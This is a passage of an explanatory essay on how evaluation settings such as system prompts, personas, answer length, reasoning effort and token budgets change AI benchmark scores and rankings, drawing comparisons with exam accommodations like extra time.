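If those three figures are right, putting every country on computers wouldn't have made the comparison neutral either, because the switch would have lowered Germany's score by 11 points more than Sweden's. But this part of the evidence is disputed. An OECD official told Tes (*More doubts cast on reliability of Pisa scores*) that the trial was not designed to support conclusions about single countries. The OECD's own analysis, *The PISA 2015 Field Trial Mode-Effect Study*, found a statistically significant average effect in very few samples. The OECD adjusted the final 2015 results for mode effects, but Jerrim's team still doubted that they were fully comparable with earlier results.

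When NAEP switched its maths and reading tests to tablets in 2017, it also ran a bridge study to estimate the effect of the change, as Tindal describes. An AI evaluator who replaces a harness can do the same by running some of the old models in both harnesses, much as METR reran its models when it changed its testing software.

### Trying hard and ordinary work

Exams usually aim at maximum performance, which is what people can do when they know someone is testing them and they try their hardest. Typical performance is what they do on an ordinary day, and it can be very different. *Relations Between Measures of Typical and Maximum Job Performance* (Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli, 1988) compared supermarket cashiers' speed in a short timed test with their usual speed at the till. The two measures correlated only weakly, so a shop that hired based on the test would often have missed the people who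 were fastest at work.

PISA has no consequences for the pupils who take it, and some may not try very hard. Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Success in Education*, tested whether this affects comparisons between countries. They gave pupils in the United States and Shanghai a short test of PISA maths questions. Just before it began, they gave some of the pupils about $25 and told them they would lose a dollar for every question they didn't get right. The pupils had no time to study, so the money could only affect how hard they tried. The American pupils did better with the money, and the pupils in Shanghai did about the same.

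The researchers estimated that this much extra effort would have moved the United States from 36th to 19th place in the 2012 PISA maths ranking. The estimate assumes that other countries' scores stay the same, although their pupils might also try harder for money, and the experiment covered only a handful of schools. Even so, it is good evidence that the same test conditions can affect groups differently. Nobody gets paid for taking PISA, and that seems to lower scores more in some places than others.

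Testing a language model with strong elicitation corresponds to measuring its maximum performance, and testing it with default settings and ordinary users' prompts corresponds to measuring its typical performance. A buyer usually needs the typical figure, while someone who wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack needs the maximum. Either figure allows a reasonable comparison, but only if the same one is used for every model.

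### Four AI settings

The easiest setting to judge is the message format. Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers show where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and different model families use different markers. An API normally adds the right ones, but someone who runs open models on their own computers may have to add them. A maths or programming test isn't meant to measure how well a model handles another family's markers, so giving each model its own format is a fair accommodation, like a large-print exam paper. But if one model's format also includes a system prompt with advice on how to solve the tasks, the other models should get that advice too.

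Whether it's fair to let a model retain its reasoning depends more on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Human players remember their own plans from one move to the next, so retaining reasoning is an accommodation if the benchmark is supposed to measure how well a model works out unfamiliar games, but a modification if it's supposed to measure how well a model manages with only its own written notes. We can't settle this from the ARC-AGI-3 scores, because the latest models all came close to the maximum with their developers' memory features. As in Runyan's experiment, those that started with the highest scores had the least room to gain.

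The calculator rule works well for custom tools. A tool that runs code is a modification in a test of mental arithmetic but ordinary equipment in a test of data analysis. A search engine can turn a test of knowledge into a test of looking things up. Tools built for one particular benchmark, such as the harnesses for single ARC-AGI-3 games, deserve the most suspicion. One way to check a tool is to give it to a much weaker model. If that model does nearly as well as the strong one, the tool is probably supplying most of the ability, unless the tasks have become so easy that both models score near the maximum.

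A larger token budget is the nearest equivalent of extra time in an exam, and whether it is fair depends on whether the test is meant to measure how efficiently a model uses tokens. An equal-budget comparison does measure this, so giving one model more tokens would defeat the purpose. But if the test is whether a model can solve a problem at all, a tight limit is an irrelevant obstacle. The best remedy is to give every model enough tokens, just as Cuff and colleagues recommend giving everyone enough time in exams. They mention that counting the unanswered questions at the end of an exam is one way to measure whether it is too rushed. Similarly, an evaluator can count the responses that the token limit cut off and raise the limit for all models until hardly any are.

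Recording how many tokens each model used is also useful, because a higher limit is unlikely to change the score of a model that stops long before its current one. Similarly, *Policy makers have important roles in the extended time accommodations process*, a guide for American education officials, reports that most pupils allowed extra time didn't use any of it.

### Where the comparison with exams breaks down

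An AI developer designs both the model and the aids that go with it, whereas an exam candidate with dyslexia designed neither the condition nor the exam board's rules on extra time. The developer could train a model to rely on retained reasoning and then truthfully report that the model does badly without it. The origin of that need matters in a controlled comparison, where each developer could ask for whatever suits its own model, but not to a customer who will use the feature anyway.

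Aids for models can also supply judgement that an exam accommodation would not. A scribe is a fair accommodation for a candidate who can't write, because the scribe only takes dictation. Compaction is more like a scribe who knows the subject, because it requires judgement about what is important enough to keep in the summary. If a different model writes the summaries, the score partly reflects that model's ability.

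Exam boards also get evidence of need from outside the exam, such as a diagnosis or a test of reading speed. This is a useful check on teachers, who recommended far more accommodations than their pupils' results justified in two experiments that Sireci and colleagues review. A model has no diagnosis, and its developer's recommendation is less independent than a teacher's, so the best substitute is the record of the run. Answers that stop mid-sentence, tool requests in the wrong format and plans that the harness discarded all show an obstacle independently of the final score.

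The numbers from human testing don't apply to AI models, so a boost of 0.24 standard deviations from extra time doesn't predict what more tokens will do for a model. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, stress that test developers calibrate their tests on a particular human population, and that the same score may mean something else for a language model. Exam researchers can also average over many people with an obstacle and many without it, while an AI evaluator may have only two models. If one model gains more from a setting, that alone doesn't show that it had an obstacle.

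Evaluators can compare test conditions on the same AI model much more easily than researchers can on the same person. People remember the questions and get tired, so researchers have to divide them into random groups or vary the order of the conditions, and Cuff and colleagues found that many studies of extra time had not done this properly. A model can start afresh on every run, provided that the harness carries nothing over from earlier runs. Evaluators who are unsure whether a setting is fair can therefore run every model with and without it and publish both scores, though cost is the main obstacle.

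## Set the system prompt and the length of answers

Instructions and answer length are among the easiest settings to change, since neither needs new software. They can affect both how well the model does the task and whether a right answer is marked correct. Several of the largest effects in published experiments come at least partly from the marking.

### Templates and task instructions

OpenAI's simple-evals, one of the four GPQA-Diamond codebases described earlier, uses different system prompts for different models. According to Epoch AI, it gives "You are a helpful assistant." to models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, a long system prompt to Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and no system prompt to reasoning models, which generate hidden reasoning before they answer. Anyone who uses this code to compare GPT-4.1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore changes the system prompt along with the model.

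The distortion on GPQA-Diamond is probably small. Epoch AI found no significant difference between prompts and temperatures when it tested gpt-oss, and the scores that developers publish for GPQA-Diamond match those from independent runs, even though nearly everyone uses different code. Epoch AI concludes that the prompt usually has little effect on modern reasoning models in simple benchmarks, though it mattered more for older models. But GPQA-Diamond has too few questions to reliably detect small differences. With two independent runs and scores near 77%, a 2-point difference becomes significant only at about 3,400 questions, 17 times as many as the benchmark has.

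The effect is much larger when only the prompt specifies the form of the answer. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tested the small open model phi-3.5-mini on Civil Comments, a set of online comments to classify. Without a system prompt or worked examples, nearly all its responses could not be read as one of the permitted answers. With a system prompt, almost none had this problem, and accuracy was about the same with zero, two or four worked examples. Adding examples without a system prompt also helped, but less.

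*Augur* (2026), which describes a product for rehearsing business decisions, reports the same problem in its own models. In each of 11 test cases, the model had to choose one of five permitted actions. With the product's own prompt, three versions of the model got six to eight cases right (54.5% to 72.7%). With a generic prompt, they proposed actions that weren't on the list, such as delaying the release, and accuracy fell sharply. The version that did best with the product's prompt did worst with the generic one, dropping from eight right answers to none, because its training had tied its answers closely to the product's format. Eleven cases are far too few to rank the three versions, but a drop that large is not chance.

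Task instructions can also help one model more than another. *One Battle After Another* (2025) measures how well models follow instructions over a long conversation, using a default system prompt that explains the task. The researchers removed that prompt from 50 conversations and measured the share of replies that satisfied every instruction.

| Model | With system prompt | Without | Change in points |
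|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.2% | 62.0% | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.3% | 53.4% | −1.8 |
| Llama 4 | 46.5% | 48.7% | +2.2 |

Gemini leads Llama 4 by 21.6 points with the prompt and by 13.3 without it. The order of the models doesn't change, but more than a third of Gemini's lead depends on the prompt. The sample is small, so the changes for DeepSeek and Llama 4 may be noise.

Developers sometimes write a prompt for one model only. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported 74.9% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, against 69.1% for the older o3. According to a note under the chart, GPT-5 had a short prompt emphasising thorough verification, and the same prompt did not benefit o3. This is a reasonable way to compare each model in its best setup, but OpenAI did not give GPT-5's score without the prompt, so readers can't tell how much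 of the 5.8-point gap would remain if neither model had it.

### Personas

Many people begin a prompt by giving the model a persona, such as "You are an expert in math." *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system-level instructions, cites studies in which personas helped, had no measurable effect, or did harm.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), one of the larger experiments, suggests why the results vary. It tested nine open models on 27 tasks with 21,575 questions in all. Telling a model that it was an expert in the subject helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. The average gains were small, at about 0.8 points for each step towards a narrower speciality, such as from history to ancient history. Some models did worse. When told it was a narrow specialist, Gemma-2-27b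 scored lower on 22% of tasks and higher on half as many.

The researchers also gave the models personas with details that should make no difference, such as the name Gustavo or a favourite colour of green. These details lowered scores on average, and by almost 30 points in the worst case. For each task, the study compared the worst score from 12 names or 6 colours with the score without a persona. The difference was significant on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model.

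Choosing the worst result exaggerates the problem. Suppose that names have no effect and each one has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly harmful by accident. The chance that at least one of 12 looks harmful is then

1 − 0.975¹² = 26%

if the tests are independent, and for 6 colours it is 14%. The lowest figure in the study, 14% for a small Qwen model with colours, is therefore about what chance could produce without a correction. The highest, 59%, is well beyond it. One of the two models with that figure was Llama-3.1-70B, so size is no protection. Some of the big drops may still be changes in format, since the study extracted answers by matching text patterns.

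In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that called for a logical or an empathetic personality on three small models. Most scores fell by 2 points or less, but on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Llama 3.2 3B lost 3.7 points with the logical prompt and 5.65 with the empathetic one. Qwen2.5 3B lost about 2 points with either. Giving both models the same empathetic prompt would therefore change the gap between them by 3.65 points. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) also reports that one persona made Qwen3-8B significantly less reliable at following instructions but had little or no effect on LLaMA-3.3-70B.

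On a benchmark with clear answers, a persona usually changes the score by at most a point or two. But the effect can be much larger for particular combinations of model, task and wording, and nobody can yet predict which. That is a good reason to leave personas out of a capability comparison unless the product under test uses one.

### Companies' own prompts

Companies add their own system prompts to their consumer apps, and these are often far longer than a benchmark's. Few experiments have tested how they affect capability. The closest is in *PersistBench* (2026), which measures whether models misuse what they remember about a user, for instance by bringing it into an unrelated conversation. Its main experiments used a system prompt based on ChatGPT's. *PersistBench* then reran 50 samples with prompts modelled on Claude's and Gemini's and found no systematic difference. This is only weak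 evidence that the choice of system prompt doesn't affect capability, because the prompts were shortened to save money and the benchmark tests how models handle memories, not how well they solve problems.

A prompt can also change how willing a model is to answer without changing what it can tell apart. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports this result in its title. The study ran each model in 73 configurations: one with no system prompt, and the rest with eight kinds of instruction at three levels of clarity, each in three wordings. Varying the wording helps separate the effect of an instruction from the effect of its phrasing.

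An invented example shows the difference between bias and discriminability. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones. With an instruction to be directly helpful, it refuses 70% and 5%. A usual measure of discriminability is

*d′* = *z*(share of harmful requests refused) − *z*(share of harmless requests refused)

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. It comes to 2.1 before the instruction and 2.2 after. The model distinguishes the two kinds of request about equally well, but a benchmark that counted only refusals of harmful requests would show a 20-point fall. The same thing can happen on a capability test if the model may decline to answer or reply that it doesn't know.

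### Three ways to shorten an answer

A verbosity setting, an instruction to be brief and a hard cut-off all shorten answers, but evaluators should treat them as separate settings.

OpenAI introduced a verbosity parameter with GPT-5, separate from the reasoning effort setting. It can be set to low, medium (the default) or high. OpenAI says explicit instructions take precedence over the parameter, so a request for a five-paragraph essay should produce five paragraphs at any level, though the paragraphs may be longer or shorter. The parameter therefore has less effect when a benchmark prompt prescribes the form of the answer.

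Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, gave GPT-5 the 46 maths problems from South Korea's university entrance exam at every combination of four reasoning effort levels and three verbosity levels. Raising the effort from minimal to high raised the score from 82.6 to 100, while verbosity made almost no difference. However, the test could have missed a small effect, because one problem is worth about 2 points and a perfect score can't improve. The answers were also all whole numbers or multiple-choice options. Verbosity could matter more when the task is to produce text, such as a report, or when the model does little private thinking and has to work the problem out in its answer.

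Before relying on the verbosity parameter, an evaluator can check that it works by comparing average answer lengths at low and high. In *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user complained that the low setting had no effect with reasoning switched off. Another thought it worked, and reported that the model receives the setting as a line of text with a number from 1 to 10, where low is 1, medium is 2 and high is 5. These are users' observations and may not apply to other models.

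An instruction to be brief also changes how the model approaches the task. A model with no private thinking can only work through a problem in its visible text, so a fifty-word answer leaves it at most fifty words of working. A hard cut-off, such as the token limit described earlier, stops the output, sometimes before the answer, without making the model more concise. It is therefore useful for limiting costs but unsuitable for testing whether short answers are better.

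### Do large models do better when they are brief?

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) makes the strongest claim about length. Hakim tested 31 open and commercial models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), small models (up to 10 billion parameters) beat large ones (at least 70 billion) by more than 5 points. Hakim suspected that the large models made mistakes because they wrote too much.

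To test this, he gave those 115 problems to three small and four large models with three kinds of prompt. The control was the original prompt. The brief prompt limited the length of the answer, for example to under 50 words for a maths problem. The direct prompt asked for the answer alone.

| Prompt | Small models | Large models | Small models' lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 |
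| Brief | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 |
| Direct | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 |

The brief prompt raised the large models' scores by 26.3 points and lowered the small models' scores by 3.1. A large model's typical answer shrank from 197 tokens to 78. On two benchmarks, GSM8K (school maths problems) and MMLU-STEM (the science and maths part of MMLU), the large models overtook the small ones. Hakim concludes that standard prompts hide abilities that large models have.

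Hakim's choice of problems weakens that conclusion. He used problems that large models had already failed, and some of those failures were chance effects of the prompt's wording. Suppose a model gets 80% of problems right with any prompt, but which ones it fails varies at random with the wording. On the problems it failed with the first prompt, it would get about 80% right with a second, even if the second did nothing useful. Repeating the control prompt doesn't rule this out. Hakim always took the most likely next token, so the control run should largely reproduce the original failures, while the brief prompt changes the wording and can therefore change which problems the model fails.

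Chance is probably not the whole explanation. The small models were on the list because they had done well, so chance should have made them lose ground with a new prompt, yet they lost only 3.1 points. But the brief prompt could also have helped both groups by asking for a letter on multiple-choice questions. It asked for "just the letter and ONE sentence explanation", while the control prompt contained only the question and the word "Answer". The marking script counted an answer as wrong if it found no letter, so some of the gain may come from answers in which it could now find one.

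The results for the five benchmarks fit this explanation rather well. The last column below gives the share of errors that Hakim attributed to over-reasoning (long but faulty argument) when he read 100 wrong answers from large models.

| Benchmark | Problems | Small models' lead, control | Small models' lead, brief | Did the control prompt state the form of the answer? | Errors from over-reasoning |
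|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 | No | 43% |
| MMLU-STEM | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 | No | 52% |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 | No | 41% |
| GSM8K | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 | No | 76% |
| BoolQ | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 | Yes | 82% |

BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, is the only benchmark where the brief prompt did not narrow the gap. Its control prompt already included the instruction to answer only "Yes" or "No". BoolQ also has the highest share of over-reasoning errors, so brevity should have helped most there if over-reasoning were the main problem. Hakim's explanation is that reading a passage requires more elaboration, which is possible but doesn't explain why the three multiple-choice benchmarks, with the lowest shares of over-reasoning, improved most.

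Hakim checked the marking script by hand on 200 randomly chosen responses and found it right on 98.5% of them. But a random sample is weak evidence about these 115 problems. An error rate of 1.5% over all 46,035 answers would mean about 690 mistakes, and choosing the problems that large models failed would also pick out those where the script had misread the models' answers.

GSM8K is the best evidence for Hakim's view because its brief prompt limited length without specifying an answer format. Even so, the large models' lead of 7.7 points equals one problem out of 13, and their lead on MMLU-STEM is less than two problems out of 11. The script also accepted a number after an equals sign, and long calculations contain many of those. The 512-token limit could also have cut off the longest answers.

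Two of the four large models, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, were below Hakim's threshold for a large model. He acknowledges that he chose the large models partly for their tendency to overthink, and calls the 67% reduction in the gap an upper bound. Even if all 26.3 points were real, they would add only about 2 points to a large model's score on the full set, because they apply to just 7.7% of the problems. The effect of the brief prompt on the other 1,370 problems is unknown and might well be negative.

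A better experiment would run every model on all 1,485 problems with three prompts that specify the answer format in the same words. The first would set no length, the second would ask for brevity, and the third would reword the rest of the first prompt. Any gain from asking for brevity beyond the gain from rewording would be an effect of length. For now, Hakim's study is good evidence that changing the prompt can affect large and small models very differently on selected problems, but weak evidence that long answers cause the difference.

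Other research does connect long answers with mistakes. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which wordy answers were less accurate and showed more signs of uncertainty. That could mean models write more when a problem is hard for them, in which case making them write less wouldn't help. The paper also cites a result closer to Hakim's claim. Chiang and Lee found that models often did calculations on questions that needed none, and introduced errors by doing so.

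### How length affects marking

A pattern-matching script is more likely to misread a long answer, because it may pick up an option that the model considered and rejected. Formatting can also cause errors, as in the earlier example of GPT-4's apparent decline at coding. In that 2023 study by Stanford and Berkeley researchers, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, largely because of formatting marks around the code.

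When a task has no single right answer, people or other language models judge the responses, and they tend to favour long ones. In studies that Borisov and colleagues review, GPT-4 preferred the longer of two answers of similar quality. Chiang and Lee found that GPT-4 would even prefer a long wrong answer to a short right one.

Models differ greatly in how much they write by default. Borisov and colleagues gave 76 models 304 requests for which a short answer is enough, such as the capital of Australia or a one-line command. They counted the characters each model wrote beyond the shortest sufficient answer, and the typical excess varied about tenfold between models. If a judge favors long answers, default settings may therefore give one model a large advantage over another.

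System prompts can affect judges in the same way. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open questions with and without an expert role, and Claude Haiku 4.5 marked the answers out of five. The overall score hardly changed, from 4.39 without a role to 4.38 with the best method of choosing one. But depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55 and accuracy from 4.05 to 4.01. The answers with roles were also longer, which may account for some of the higher depth score. Roles helped when people wanted advice and hurt when they wanted an explanation, so the mix of questions largely determines which prompt scores higher.

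One remedy is to adjust the ranking for length. In a simplified form of the method of Dubois and colleagues (2024), an analyst fits this equation to many judged pairs:

log-odds that A beats B = difference in quality + *b* × difference in length

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of winning and the chance of losing, and *b* measures how much the judge favours length. The analyst then calculates how often A would have won if both answers had been equally long. Suppose A wins 60% of the time, so its log-odds are 0.41, and its longer answers contributed 0.50. Without that contribution, the log-odds would be −0.09 and A would win 48% of the time. Borisov and colleagues report that this adjustment made the rankings harder to manipulate with long answers and brought them closer to those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers.

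The adjustment can go too far. Hu and colleagues (2024), also in that review, argue that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. If users want that information, adjusting for length discards some real quality. They propose comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length instead. An evaluator who doesn't know what users prefer can publish the ranking with and without the adjustment.

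Human voters respond to style too. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation in Chatbot Arena. Its answers were long, chatty and full of emoji, and it came second. The version that Meta released to the public came about 32nd when the arena tested it. The two versions had different weights, so this was not strictly a difference in settings. But they shared a name, and anyone who chose Llama 4 for its ranking got a different model from the one people had voted for.

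### Choosing the instructions

An evaluator has several reasonable options for the system prompt.

| System prompt | Reason to choose it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None for any model | It is simple and easy to reproduce | Some models lose a default they normally have, or give unreadable answers |
| The same for every model | It suits a controlled comparison | The wording may help one model more than another |
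| Each developer's recommendation | Each model runs as its developer intended | Any advice in a recommended prompt becomes part of the comparison |
| The best one found for each model | It shows what each model can do | The result depends on how hard someone searched |
| The product's own | It shows what customers will get | The prompt may change, and outsiders may not be able to see it |

Developers recommend different system prompts. According to *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Qwen2.5 models come with a default system prompt, while the developers of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 recommend an empty one. The study followed these recommendations for its 36 models, and found in a separate test that the default usually gave the best results. Running every model without a system prompt can therefore favor some models over others.

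For most controlled comparisons, a sensible compromise is to keep each developer's recommended system prompt, provided it contains no advice on the task, and to put identical task instructions in the user's message. Those instructions should state the exact form the answer must take. If the aim is to measure each model's best performance, the evaluator should try the same number of prompts on every model and choose each model's prompt using practice questions that don't count towards the score.

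When a script marks the answers, the default length is usually right, because the form of the final line matters more than the number of words before it. If people or models judge the answers, the evaluator should record the average answer length for each tested model and consider asking all the tested models for about the same length. An evaluator who wants to test brevity should change only the length, not the format instructions.

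Whatever the prompt, the evaluator should count wrong answers separately from those the scoring program can't read. Suppose one model scores 75% with no unreadable answers and another scores 70% with 12% unreadable. The second model's true score could be anywhere from 70% to 82%, so the ranking is unknown until a person reads those answers.

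## Set reasoning effort, token limits and sampling

According to Anthropic's *Effort*, the reasoning effort setting for Claude models affects every token a model writes, including its thinking before it answers, so a lower level also means fewer and shorter tool requests. The setting isn't a fixed budget, and a model at low effort still thinks about a hard problem, though less than it would at a higher level.

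### The same label can mean different amounts of thinking

Each company defines its own effort levels, even when the labels match. "High" is the top level for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but only the third of five for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, which also offer xhigh and max. A label can also mean different things for two models from the same company. Anthropic calibrated the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Sonnet 5, and it advises users to test the levels again instead of keeping their old setting.

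Defaults differ too. The table draws on Anthropic's page, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and documentation from Google Cloud.

| Model | Levels | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
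| GPT-6.1 Sol | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low, medium, high | high |
| Gemini 3 Flash | minimal, low, medium, high | high |

The Gemini models in the table are a generation old, and newer ones may have different defaults. For example, docs.rs, which hosts documentation for programming libraries, lists medium as the default for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

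Leaving the effort unset is therefore risky. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for developers, lists the default as medium for GPT-5 and none for GPT-5.1. Someone who compared the two at their defaults would be comparing a model that reasons with one that doesn't. Claude Opus 5.5 also has a lower default than Opus 5, though by only one level. A gateway can also change the level before it reaches the model. Vercel's gateway, which gives access to many companies' models, converts every level except low to high for Gemini 3 models, unless the user sets Google's own parameter. It is safest to set the effort explicitly and record how many tokens each model used, because the token counts show whether the setting took effect.

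### How scores change with effort

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025) reports GPT-5's scores at all four of its effort levels on an index that combines eight benchmarks. The model scored 44 at minimal effort, 64 at low, 67 at medium and 68 at high, while token use rose from 3.5 million at minimal to 82 million at high. GPT-5 scored below OpenAI's older o3 at low effort but set a new record at high effort, so the ranking of these two models depended on the effort level.

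Anthropic describes a similar flattening for Fable 5.2, which gets most of the gain by the "high" effort setting and improves unevenly above it. The shape of the curve can also depend on the harness, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

On some tasks, more thinking doesn't improve results. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) asked 77 models to count the identical symbols in a sequence, with thinking on and off, and measured the length up to which each model usually counted correctly. The median change in that length was zero, although the typical model used 224 times as many tokens when thinking. *ReasonBENCH* varied the effort of three models from minimal to high, with ten runs at each level, and found no reliable improvement in quality on its tasks, even though output tokens rose steadily.

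Effort still matters despite these results. A 20-point jump across eight benchmarks is too large to be noise, and effort also made a big difference on the Korean maths exam described earlier. The benefit depends on the task, so a curve from one benchmark is weak evidence about another.

### How scores change with the token budget

An agent that works on a task for hundreds of steps can use millions of tokens, and the evaluator has to stop it somewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied how much the stopping point matters. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks. A budget covered everything a model read, thought and wrote. For each attempt, the researchers noted how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. On tasks with a right or wrong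 result, this gives

score(*t*) = attempts that succeeded within *t* tokens / all attempts

One long attempt thus gives a result for every smaller budget. This method assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a smaller budget, which may not be true if the model is told its limit and adjusts its work to fit.

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Extended budget | Average gain in points |
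|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

On the first two benchmarks the gains varied so much between models that the reported spread was nearly as large as the average. A bigger budget there changes the gaps between models as well as their scores. (FrontierMath had only 12 problems in this study, so its figure is rough.)

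Part of the gain comes from extra guesses, because the models could submit many answers and an attempt counted as a success if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the models learned whether each answer was correct and 8.3 when they didn't. The larger figure is realistic for someone who can check answers automatically. A user who must trust the model's last answer should expect a smaller gain. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks.

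McFadyen and colleagues also propose a way to tell whether a curve has levelled off:

growth at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

The result is in points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they treat the curve as nearly flat when it is below 1. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a result below 1 means that the last doubling of tokens added less than 0.3 points. By this test, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens. But with 86 tasks and five attempts at each, two more successes during the last doubling are enough to push a curve over the threshold. The test is therefore more useful for spotting curves that are clearly still rising than for judging borderline ones.

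### Budgets in cyber tests

Larger token budgets substantially improve success on cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that, for about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of points. AISI gives the example of a model that might go from 5% success at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, which is about 5.4 points per doubling.

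Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did, so a small shared budget can hide some of a new model's lead and make progress look slower. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete doubled every 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and every 40 to 50 days with 50 million.

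OpenAI cites a gain of up to 59% from using ten times the tokens in AISI's simulated cyberattacks. This figure is harder to interpret, because OpenAI doesn't say what it is a percentage of. If a model goes from completing 10 of an attack's 32 steps to completing 16, it completes 60% more steps, but its score rises by only 19 percentage points. The 59% is also the largest gain observed, so it would be a mistake to add 59 points to a score or apply the percentage to a different model.

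More recent results suggest that some models do reach a limit. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, McFadyen and colleagues found that three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The newest model had levelled off at a high score, and the oldest had also levelled off, probably because it couldn't get any further.

### When the limit cuts off the answer

A limit on a single response causes a different problem, because unfinished answers usually count as wrong:

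score = share of answers finished × accuracy on finished answers

If a model finishes 85% of its answers and gets 80% of those right, it scores 68%. Another model that finishes 98% and gets 75% of those right scores 73.5%. Leaving out the unfinished answers would not make the comparison fair. Long answers tend to come from hard questions, so the first model's 80% is probably higher than it would be if the model had finished every answer.

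Thinking counts towards the token limit for Claude models, even when the user can't see it. A limit that is harmless at low effort may therefore cut off many answers at high effort. The sample code on Anthropic's page allows 4,096 tokens at medium effort. The page suggests starting at 64,000 for Opus 5 at xhigh or max, and using the model's maximum of 128,000 for programming with Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same maximum for GPT-6 Astra.

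In Dai and Fan's counting test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could count between 320 and 424 symbols with a limit of 8,192 tokens, but its apparent capacity was only between 39 and 65 in a side experiment with a limit of 128 tokens. The model had begun to write out its counting in words, and the lower limit cut off 400 of its 460 replies in the basic format. In the main study, the researchers labelled results that depended on the token limit and left them out of their claims about ability.

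Reasoning effort and token limits can each change how models compare. *SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models on 340 new graduate-level and research-level maths problems. A model's score is the share of problems it solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Effort | Token limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | medium | 16,384 | 18.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | high | 16,384 | 26.5% |
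| GPT-OSS-120B | high | 81,920 | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | no setting | 16,384 | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | no setting | 81,920 | 22.4% |

Higher reasoning effort raised GPT-OSS-120B's score by 7.9 points, and the longer token limit added another 3.2. At medium effort and the shorter limit, GPT-OSS-120B leads Qwen3-235B by 3.5 points. If only Qwen gets the longer limit, Qwen leads by 3.8. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so either lead could be due to chance, but the longer limit clearly helped Qwen, raising its score by 7.3 points.

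### Three ways to match two models

An evaluator can run both models at the same effort label, give both the same budget, or measure each model's score across a range of budgets. In this invented example, which model scores higher depends on the method.

| Effort | Model A: score | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Model B: score | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 40% | 10,000 | $0.10 | 45% | 20,000 | $0.40 |
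| medium | 50% | 20,000 | $0.20 | 60% | 40,000 | $0.80 |
| high | 58% | 40,000 | $0.40 | 70% | 80,000 | $1.60 |
| max | 60% | 80,000 | $0.80 | 76% | 160,000 | $3.20 |

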